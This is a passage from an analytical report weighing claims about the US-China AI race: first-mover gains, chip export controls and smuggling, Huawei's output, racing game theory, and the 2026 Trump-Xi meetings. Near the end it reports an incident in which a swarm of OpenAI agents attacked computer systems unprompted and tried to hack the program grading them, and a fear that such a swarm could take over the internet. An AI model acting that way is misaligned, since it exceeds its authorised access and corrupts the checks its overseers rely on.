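These shares largely reflect the numbers Sytsma put in, so they are not probabilities. The value that governs self-improvement is equally likely to fall anywhere from −0.30 to 0.50, and anything above zero counts as an intelligence explosion, so about five-eighths of the futures had one by assumption. The top of that range also assumes that only the leader automates its AI research. The two widening effects each range from 0 to 1, and Sytsma says there is no precedent for estimating them. Their product is 0.25 at their midpoints, while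 the product of the closing rates is at most 0.108, so in the simplest version a typical lead grows however fast the follower copies.

In the model, a hundredfold gap can occur without an intelligence explosion, though it rarely does. The results also suggest that the arrival date matters less than what happens afterwards. Where investment responded quickly, lengthening the head start from 3 months to 24 raised the share of hundredfold gaps from 46% to 62%.

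An AGI that can invent can also copy, so a follower with a slightly older system could use it to work out how the leader's products were made. How much this would help depends on whether AGI speeds up copying as much as inventing, and there is no evidence on that yet.

### What "first" would mean

People would have to agree on what AGI is to know who reached it first. Jan Krikke complains in Asia Times that American policy aims at a target nobody can define, and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling AGI "not a super useful term". The table gives four possible finish lines, and different countries could be first to cross different ones.

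| Finish line | Who could tell | What the first to arrive would gain |
|---|---|---|
| AI does most office work as well as people | Employers, gradually | More output, if its companies adopt the AI |
| AI does all of a lab's research | Mainly the lab itself | Faster progress, at least until rivals do the same |
| AI also does most physical work | Anyone who can observe the factories | Faster growth, mostly where the robots are |
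| AI can stop rivals from building their own | Perhaps nobody, until someone uses it | Everything, if its owner chooses to use it |

The premise is nearly certain under the last definition, but only because that definition already assumes the power to exclude everyone else. This gives no reason to think that a system meeting any of the other three definitions would have that power.

It may also be hard to tell when a country has reached AGI. In 1949, American aircraft carrying paper filters collected radioactive dust from the Soviet nuclear test, and some senior officials still refused to believe it. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* points out that there is no comparable way to detect superintelligence, and that people may accept its arrival only gradually.

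Timing can still matter even if the line is blurred. In Gan's model, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, and it covers half that distance in the last three months. A rival three months behind would be only halfway there when the leader finished. The rival would finish three months later, so the advantage of being first would be whatever the leader could do in those three months that the rival could not undo.

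How people define AGI already affects their advice. In exercises that Predd, Chessen and Smith ran for RAND (*Infinite Potential*, 2025), participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had to act, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

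### Ratings

The case for building fast depends on a small lead being decisive or on markets locking in the winner. The evidence so far does not support market lock-in either. But nobody has observed a market with AGI in it, so the claim that AGI's gains would certainly spread is also unsupported.

The claim about arrival dates gets a higher rating because a weaker version of it is sound. Being first does bring temporary gains in some fields, such as finding software flaws. The economist Jason Furman likewise expects it to matter only in some areas, according to Sweet (2026), in *Who’ll win AI race?*

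| Claim | Rating | What would raise it | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gains are exclusive: the second country gets little | Unsupported | Leading companies keep their best models to themselves for a year or more, and rivals fail to reproduce them | Rivals keep matching new abilities within months, and prices keep falling |
| The gains are permanent | Unsupported | A leader's advantage in income or technology keeps widening after rivals have automated their own AI research | A follower catches up after a leader has automated most of its research |
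| The gains depend on arriving first | Supported with caveats | Early users keep their customers after better or cheaper models appear | Countries that adopt AI widely gain more than the country that invented it |

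## Whether chip controls preserve the lead

Chip controls are the American government's main attempt to keep China behind in AI. They preserve the lead only if they reduce the number of advanced chips that Chinese companies can use, the shortage leaves those companies with less compute for frontier work, and having less compute makes their models weaker. Even if one of these conditions fails, the controls may still hinder Chinese weapons research or surveillance.

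CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* gives the basic reasoning behind chip controls. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, and by 2030 a frontier model could take millions, so a country that cannot get that many would fall out of the race. Some people expect even more from the controls. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) describes a belief in Washington that chip design, cloud services and frontier research will let the United States "lock in" its advantage.

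### The rules since 2022

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of these chips and the tools for making them. The US government has since changed its policy several times.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools | Tighter |
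| October 2023 | Ban extends to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule creates a worldwide licensing system | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| Summer 2025 | Licences for the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of sales of the H200, a much better chip | Looser |
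| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad | Tighter |

The H200 decision mainly affected how many chips China could buy legally. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the AI policy research group IAPS, calculates that sales up to the export cap would raise China's total processing power by over 250% relative to its projected 2026 level. In the same month, members of Congress were trying to restrict China's access to rented chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that Washington was sending mixed signals about its aims. H200 shipments had stopped by late November, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

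Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an Nvidia chip could legally rent the same chip in Malaysia. A new rule, which BIS filed on 16 November, is meant to prevent companies from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

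"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts use for comparison, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips working closely together, so the rule prevents Chinese companies from renting a cluster large enough for this but still allows some ordinary cloud use.

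The rule also requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States. Chinese chip designers will find it harder to get foreign manufacturers to make their chips. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. No one can judge the rule's effects from models released by early December 2026.

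### Smuggled and rented chips

The controls have failed to keep many restricted chips out of China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up there. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them.

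Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records the country that made a server, while Taiwan records the country it shipped the server to, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. Many of these servers may be ordinary ones that the controls do not cover, but those coming through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is what AI servers cost.

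This is good evidence that AI servers reach China by indirect routes, but it does not establish the full 1.5 gigawatts. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. If each server cost $400,000 and held eight chips, that would be about 220,000 chips. Some of these could be H200s sold under licence. The rest of the estimate depends on private data from SemiAnalysis, which believes the largest flow is chips re-exported from the United States.

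The best-documented case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American chips to Chinese customers. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, recounts its history in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, relying partly on New York Times reporting. In November 2023, three weeks after BIS banned sales to Chinese-headquartered companies everywhere, a newly created Singaporean firm took ownership of Megaspeed. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers or experience running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash.

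Alibaba then became Megaspeed's main customer, and Megaspeed raised billions of dollars, which it spent on AI chips. Sellers did not need a licence because Megaspeed was formally a Singaporean company. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but it continued to get chips from other Nvidia customers. McGuire suggests that one of these may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US trade blacklist. American rules do not prohibit selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States.

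BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian entities in late November 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, cites reports that the Commerce Department had earlier paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS.

On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he probably became aware around 2025 that some Nvidia chips might be reaching China through smugglers. He said he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he could not be held accountable for whom his customers sold to. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed but did not get a number. Huang had strong commercial reasons to play down smuggling, so his testimony is strong evidence that it happens, but it does not establish the scale. McGuire leaves it to investigators to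 determine what Nvidia knew.

Renting was legal and may have provided as much compute as smuggling. In October 2026 the Russian site ServerNews relayed a South China Morning Post report that put China's remote access to foreign chips at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast predates the November rule. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that BIS began mapping these rentals in the summer, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to them.

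One large gap, as Nanos and colleagues point out, is that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from China. Congress may close this and other gaps. McGuire expects it to pass three measures by the end of the year, including a ban on selling China any immersion lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML. These machines are the best chipmaking tools China can still buy.

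### What Huawei can make

China's other way around the controls is to make its own chips, and Huawei is its leading designer. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its newest, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing speed of Nvidia's H100 and a seventh that of the B300. In total computing power, Huawei's 2026 output would equal about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's about 23 million.

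Epoch AI's full report traces the shortage mainly to high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Without enough of it, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. South Korean companies make most of the world's supply, and China's main memory maker has only just begun producing it in quantity. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips probably use slower memory. About another third depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, which Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up this year.

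Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips combine Huawei's newest design with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei could get this memory only from Chinese suppliers, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China makes for Huawei that year would raise that share to only about 11%.

The second obstacle is the processor. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns, and export restrictions prevent it from selling them to China. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, therefore fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking layers of circuits in 2030, but Nvidia expects to stack better layers two years earlier. Somala and Bye conclude that Huawei will remain about four years behind until 2030.

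Forecasts of Huawei's production have a poor record, though. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* used 800,000 chips in 2025 as a deliberately extreme assumption, double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made about that many. In December 2025 Chhabra told the Senate that American-designed chips probably outnumbered Chinese-made ones by about a hundred to one. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia sold less than six times as many as Huawei that year. Excluding Huawei chips with foreign parts might bring the count closer to Chhabra's ratio, since many of the 2025 chips contained processors made by TSMC.

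Huawei's total compute still came out at around 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, much as the Council on Foreign Relations predicted, because Nvidia also grew quickly. Huawei is more competitive on price than on speed. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 offers about 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar as Huawei's best chip, but that the two may be equal in memory speed per dollar. Memory speed often matters more than computing power for running a finished model.

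The table lists the three sources of compute in the same units, but the figures are not strictly comparable. Huawei's figure is one year's output, while the smuggled chips arrived over several years.

| Source of compute | Approximate size in H100s |
|---|---|
| Huawei's production in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Chips rented abroad in 2026 | 1 million |
| Restricted Nvidia chips inside China | 1 million, or more if many are newer models |
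| For comparison: Nvidia's production in 2026 | 23 million |

Nvidia told investors in 2023 that China had historically accounted for 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. A fifth of Nvidia's 2026 production would be 4.6 million H100s, considerably more than all three Chinese sources combined. Chinese companies might not have kept up that share, because American companies have increased their spending so much. But even half that share would have more than doubled the compute that Huawei provides. Despite large leaks, the controls have probably kept millions of chips out of China.

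### From chips to frontier work

Rhodium compares all the AI compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, wherever the chips are. Under a transactional policy, President Trump lets Chinese firms rent chips through the big American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, Washington stops chip smuggling, restricts rental and withdraws the H200 licences. In 2027, the United States would have six times as much compute as Chinese firms under the first policy and 12 times as much under the second. The result for 2030 depends on how quickly China expands its own chip production.

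| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

In 2027 the size of the gap depends mostly on US policy. By 2030 Chinese production matters at least as much, because strict enforcement with fast Chinese growth leaves the same gap as a transactional policy with slow growth. Controls on chipmaking tools and memory therefore become more important over time than controls on finished chips, because they hold back Chinese production. Rhodium expects that the United States won't fully commit to either policy, because it fears Chinese retaliation and because influence at the White House shifts between people.

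A country's total compute can be a poor guide to what one of its labs can do. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that Google, probably the American company with the most compute, has only about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. The essay warns that China could catch up or even take the lead if it concentrated its chips better. If the United States had six times China's compute and the leading American lab had 15% of the American total, that lab would have 0.9 times as much compute as all of China. It would have 1.8 times as much as a Chinese project with half of China's chips, a smaller gap than the sixfold one between the countries.

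So far Beijing has left the country's chips scattered among companies, and the shortage is affecting frontier work. Tencent has said its next model may take longer because of the shortage, and Chinese developers say they train their best models mostly on foreign chips, through partners abroad. The November rule targets that arrangement. Counting smuggled chips overstates their usefulness for training, because they tend to arrive in small lots and a training run needs thousands of matching chips in one place.

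Chan attributes the compute shortage at Chinese labs to limited capital as well as the chip controls, so these labs would have less compute than American labs even without the controls. But Chinese companies would probably invest more if they could buy better chips, so the controls cause part of the difference in spending.

### Turning a compute gap into months

If the compute that labs use to train frontier models grows by a factor g each year, a follower with 1/G of the leader's compute has as much as the leader had

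12 × ln G / ln g

months earlier. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At 4.5-fold, a sixfold gap is worth about 14 months and a 12-fold gap about 20. Leading labs no longer publish how much compute they use, so the current rate is uncertain. If growth has slowed to threefold a year, the same gaps are worth about 20 and 27 months.

The measured lead is much shorter, mostly three to eight months. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a follower three months behind would have two-thirds of the leader's compute, and one eight months behind would have a little over a third. Chinese labs are therefore performing as if they had two to four times as much compute as a sixfold gap would give them.

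#### Efficiency

The simplest explanation is that the formula leaves out improvements in methods. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute, but the formula implicitly assumes that the follower uses the methods the leader used when it had the same amount of compute. If Chinese labs know the current methods, they get more out of that compute than the leader did 14 months ago.

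Epoch AI has estimated that better methods for language models have in the past cut the compute needed for a given result to roughly a third each year. At that rate, the leader's effective compute would grow 13.5-fold a year (4.5 × 3), and a follower with equally good methods would make up the same gap in much less time.

| Compute gap | Lag if the follower's methods are as old as its compute | Lag if the follower has current methods |
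|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 months | 5 months |
| 5 times | 13 months | 7 months |
| 6 times | 14 months | 8 months |
| 12 times | 20 months | 11 months |
| 17 times | 23 months | 13 months |

For a sixfold gap, this gives a lag of eight months, the top of the measured range. So the spread of methods could account for most of the discrepancy, even if Chinese labs are no cleverer than American ones. Critics of the controls often go further and say the shortage has forced Chinese companies to become more efficient. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that they are "rapidly decoupling AI progress from sheer hardware volume". Greater efficiency would shorten the lag only if American labs could not copy the methods behind it, and companies such as DeepSeek have published theirs.

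#### Distillation

Distillation lets a lab benefit from compute that somebody else paid for, because training on a stronger model's answers saves much of the expense of producing good examples. Chhabra told the Senate that Chinese labs use it to make up for their lack of chips. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026) presents the practice as a new challenge to the chip restrictions and reports official warnings that some forms of it could violate intellectual property protections.

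How much distillation contributes is much less certain. Reuters reported in November that, according to one unnamed American official, Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. None of them published a measurement. Open models lag further on private tests than on public ones. This would happen if their makers had copied answers without gaining all the underlying ability, but also if they had trained the models on the public tests.

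Distillation can help a trailing lab stay close to the leader but cannot easily put it ahead. Distillation also does not work on models that only the leading lab can use. If American labs keep their best models private for longer, Chinese labs will have to rely more on their own compute, which would make chip controls more effective.

#### Leaked chips

Rhodium's sixfold gap already covers all the compute available to Chinese firms. Strict enforcement could double that gap only if the total included smuggled and rented chips. Smuggling and rental can therefore explain the short lead only if Rhodium undercounted them. If China had 50% more compute than Rhodium estimates, the gap would be fourfold, which implies a lead of 11 months by the first formula and about six months if methods spread freely.

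#### The share spent on training

American companies have many more customers than Chinese ones and use a lot of their chips to serve them. If a Chinese lab devoted half its compute to developing new models and an American lab a quarter, a sixfold gap in total compute would be a threefold gap in development compute. With the same methods, that would give the American lab a lead of about five months, well inside the measured range. This difference in how labs use their chips could be an important part of the answer, but the companies do not publish the figures. Tencent's decision to assign more compute to cloud customers suggests that Chinese companies also have to use chips to serve customers.

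This also means that the quality of a country's best model is an incomplete measure of the advantage compute gives it. Lennart Heim argued in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that the American advantage lay in total compute. He overestimated China's progress when he predicted that it would probably match American models that year, but his argument about compute is sound. A country with six times the compute can run far more copies of an equally good model, for businesses, the armed forces or AI research. Controls could preserve that advantage even if Chinese models caught up on every test.

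### What would have happened without controls

Chhabra told senators that the important question is where the competition would be without the controls, not whether they have been perfect. Nobody can observe what would have happened without them, and both sides assume an answer that supports their position.

Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* defended the controls in January 2025, after DeepSeek's success led many people to declare them a failure. He argued that DeepSeek had trained on tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, some smuggled and others bought before a ban covered them. He said AI smarter than nearly all people would take millions of chips, which are much harder to smuggle, so he expected the controls to matter most in 2026 and 2027. McGuire makes a similar argument and considers the flow of chips crucial to the AI race. David Feith of the Hudson Institute credits the controls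 with much of the growing gap between Chinese and American chips.

Huang argues the opposite. In Rhodium's summary, this camp holds that tighter controls only speed up China's progress towards self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute. Tao quotes a Chinese industry analyst who expects a long halt in H200 shipments to hasten the move to domestic chips. But the same article, though it appeared in a state newspaper, quotes another analyst who thinks the gap between the best Chinese and American models could last "for quite some time".

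Both sides have a financial interest. Nvidia earns money from selling chips to China, and Anthropic competes with Chinese labs.

The central claim of the self-reliance argument is sound. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. A ban therefore gives Huawei customers it would otherwise lose, and those customers help it find and fix faults. The newsletter AI Central adds that every reversal in US policy taught Chinese planners that they could lose access to American chips again. If so, alternating between loose and tight controls is worse than keeping to either, because it gives China both the chips and a reason to replace them.

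The argument has two weaknesses. First, Beijing wanted self-reliance long before 2022 and set up its national chip fund in 2014. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says the Biden-era controls "turbocharged" this effort, but it also expresses doubt that renewed sales would keep China dependent, because dependence conflicts with what Beijing wants. Second, the argument applies much better to finished chips than to chipmaking tools. A guaranteed market does not provide Huawei with an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, and selling China such machines would plainly help it make better chips.

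If Huang is entirely right, strict enforcement makes Chinese chip production grow quickly and a transactional policy keeps it slow. In Rhodium's scenarios, both policies then lead to the same fivefold gap in 2030, but strict enforcement gives the United States a 12-fold gap in 2027 instead of a sevenfold one. By this measure, strict enforcement could be worse only after 2030, when a stronger Chinese chip industry could do without American technology altogether.

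The dispute is therefore largely about timing. Anthropic and its allies expect AI to start building its own successors within months and the next few years to settle a great deal. Huang treats self-improvement as another step in ordinary progress, so in his view the 2030s matter as much as the 2020s. People who expect AGI by 2028 have good reason to accept a stronger Huawei in 2032, unlike those who expect it in 2040. Amodei and others also want controls so that the United States can slow down for safety without falling behind. Whether that would work depends on how China would respond.

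### Ratings

| Link | To the end of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Controls reduce the chips that China can use | Supported | Supported with caveats |
| Fewer chips mean less compute for frontier work | Supported with caveats | Supported with caveats |
| Less compute means weaker models | Supported with caveats | Unsupported |

Sources with opposing interests support the first link, including Chinese executives, a Chinese state newspaper and American analysts. Its rating for 2030 is lower because Chinese production may grow faster than expected and Washington may loosen the rules again. The rating would fall further if Chinese factories began making high-bandwidth memory in the quantities Huawei needs.

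The second link may not hold if Beijing gives one lab a large share of the country's chips. That lab could then have nearly as much compute as a leading American lab, even if China as a whole had far less than the United States.

The third link has the weakest support. Chinese models lag by roughly as much as the compute gap predicts if methods spread quickly, but this match depends on assumed growth rates and on unpublished figures for how labs use their chips. The rating for 2030 is even lower because nobody has good evidence that training compute, better methods and distillation will affect the lag in the same way four years from now.

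As a whole, the premise that chip controls preserve the lead is **supported with caveats** to the end of 2027 and **unsupported** for 2030.

The November rule provides a test of the third link. If strict enforcement doubles the compute gap, the lag should grow by about three to six months once Chinese labs release models trained under the new limits. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind, which would be a change of about that size. If the lag on private tests has not grown by the end of 2027 despite good enforcement, the third link deserves a lower rating. If the lag does grow, it may be impossible to tell how much of the change came from chips because, as Michael Parekh points out in a newsletter, Washington and the American labs moved against smuggling, rental and distillation in the same month.

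## Whether China would race whatever the United States does

"We cannot slow down because China will not" is a claim about how China would respond to an American choice, not about what China wants. A government that badly wanted AGI might still hold back if its rival did, because it feared losing control of the technology, while one with little interest in AGI might start a crash programme because it saw its rival running one. Evidence about Beijing's plans and Chinese companies' aims therefore cannot settle the premise.

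### Two games

A simple game-theory model shows what the premise assumes. Suppose the United States and China each choose to race or hold back. A country that races alone gains an advantage worth *a*, and its rival loses *b* by falling behind. Each country that races also adds *r* to a danger they share, such as losing control of AI. If both hold back, each scores 0. If one races alone, it scores *a* − *r* and its rival scores −*b* − *r*. If both race, neither gets ahead and each scores −2*r*.

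In both tables below, *a* is 2 and *b* is 4, and the American score comes first. In the first table the danger is small, with *r* at 1.

| Small danger (*r* = 1) | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |
| **US races** | 1, −5 | −2, −2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If China holds back, the United States scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. If China races, the United States scores −2 by racing and −5 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and score −2 when both could have scored 0 by holding back.

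In the second table *r* is 3 and nothing else has changed.

| Large danger (*r* = 3) | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0, 0 | −7, −1 |
| **US races** | −1, −7 | −6, −6 |

This is an assurance game. Racing alone now scores −1, so each country prefers to hold back if the other does. But if its rival races, a country still does better by racing too, scoring −6 instead of −7. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same.

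The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the danger (*r*) is smaller than both the gain from being ahead (*a*) and the loss from being behind (*b*). It becomes an assurance game when *r* is larger than *a* but smaller than *b*. If *r* is larger than both, a country should hold back even if its rival races.

People who think a small lead is decisive give *a* and *b* very high values, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma unless they also think the danger is enormous. If a lead brings only temporary advantages, a moderate danger is enough to stop the game from being a prisoner's dilemma. The claim that China will race whatever the United States does therefore depends partly on the claim that a lead is decisive, and the evidence that a lead is decisive is poor.

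The two governments may also see different games. In September 2026 Trump blamed warnings about AI on "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). That implies a large *a* and a small *r*. If Washington sees a prisoner's dilemma and Beijing sees an assurance game, the United States races and China races in response. Americans then take China's racing, which their own belief helped cause, as evidence that China would have raced anyway.

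For the same reason, China's rapid AI development while America does the same is weak evidence, because it would happen in either game. Cases in which one side changed its pace would be better evidence, but so far these all involve the United States speeding up. The Politburo first called for attention to 通用人工智能 five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and DeepSeek reportedly sought outside money out of fear of Mythos. Aschenbrenner himself expected leaps in American AI to wake up Beijing. If he is right, China's effort depends on America's, at least when America speeds up. There has been no American slowdown, so nobody has seen how China would respond to one.

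### What verification adds

In an assurance game, inspections help by giving each side confidence that the other is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, that confidence is not enough, because each side would gain by racing even if it were certain of the other's restraint. Inspections work there only if they detect cheating early enough for the other side to respond.

Suppose that inspectors have a probability *q* of catching a cheating country before it gets ahead, and that its rival then races too. In the first table, a country gains 1 if its cheating succeeds and loses 2 if it fails, so cheating is worthwhile only if (1 − *q*) − 2*q* is above zero, or *q* is below one third. Fairly weak inspections would therefore be enough to deter it. If being ahead were worth 20 instead of 2, inspectors would have to catch more than 90% of attempts. This is a numerical version of Aschenbrenner's objection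 to a treaty, which is a good one if a lead is worth that much.

Arms control history has examples of both kinds of response. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons three years later, but the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. China continued until 1996, then stopped and signed a test ban, although it had carried out only about 45 tests to America's thousand or more. Seismometers can detect all but small explosions, and nobody has detected a large Chinese test since, although American officials have accused China of small secret ones. But China had just finished a final series of tests, so it may have given up little by stopping.

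AI would be harder to monitor than nuclear explosions but perhaps easier than germ laboratories. Satellites can detect very large data centres, but not a better algorithm or what a company is doing with its chips. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a RAND strategy under which the United States would start developing technology now to verify possible agreements, before it knows whether it wants one. The Toda Peace Institute wants the United Nations to start work on verification that can work between rivals who don't trust each other. Both proposals assume that adequate methods do not yet exist.

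### Three meetings in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. The table compares the accounts that the two sides gave.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Firm result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The leaders discussed possible guardrails | The leaders agreed to start a government dialogue on AI | Further talks |
| Washington, September | A channel for handling AI incidents | The same | An agreement to set up the channel |
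| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails", with humans involved in military decisions | Closer communication about AI risks, with AI under human control | None published |

The dialogue announced in May revived talks that had lapsed when Trump returned to office. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) recounts that officials met in Geneva in May 2024 and that the two countries' presidents agreed that November that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed*, Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi noted that while China had announced a new dialogue, Washington had not. But Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the talks had taken place by the time of Xi's visit in September.

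China's behaviour over chips may be better evidence of how it responds than anything the leaders said. During the May summit, Reuters reported that Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. The full 750,000 chips would have provided almost as much computing power as Huawei's entire 2026 output. According to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026), the chips still weren't being shipped in mid-September.

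CSIS attributes the delay to Chinese restrictions on purchases. Fudan University puts more weight on the American terms, which gave the US government a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing. The testing requirement raised Chinese fears of tampering. A government that prioritized reaching AGI first over everything else would probably have accepted those terms. But Chinese companies could still rent good chips abroad at the time, and Beijing may have thought that buying from Nvidia would slow China down in the long run.

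In September 2026, Beijing appeared to reject a slowdown. On the 12th, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman agreed. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026).

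In the published remarks, Guo called for "open and inclusive development" but neither accepted nor refused a slower pace. According to the Associated Press's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026), the ministry was objecting to the part of Amodei's argument that called for America to curb China's AI. Washington had not offered to slow down, and Trump had played down the idea the day before. China's reply is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a real offer of mutual restraint.

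At the White House on 24 September, Xi called for AI to remain "under human control" while Trump resisted new curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). On 26 September, both governments nevertheless announced a channel for AI incidents, which CBS News reported alongside faster work on military crisis communications (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI for an attack, but it does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

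The accounts differ most over the Shenzhen meeting. jacquesthibs reports that on 20 November, the day after the meeting, Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", and Bessent said they wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. The Chinese record, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither point. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the military principle would work. For nuclear weapons, the principle repeats what Xi and then US president Joe Biden affirmed in 2024.

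Trump described an intention to agree on something. No published text from any of the meetings limits training runs, computing power or the use of AI to improve AI. The meetings are evidence that Beijing is willing to discuss AI's dangers, but a government can do that while racing as fast as it can.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei accepts much of the race argument but still wants to slow down. One reason he gave in September was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing role in building its successors. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading their work. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

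His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, so that outsiders can check what the companies promise. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
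3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

China limits how far the second step can go. Amodei says that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because otherwise China could pull ahead and dominate them militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, quotes and summarises this passage in *The Race to What?* (2026).

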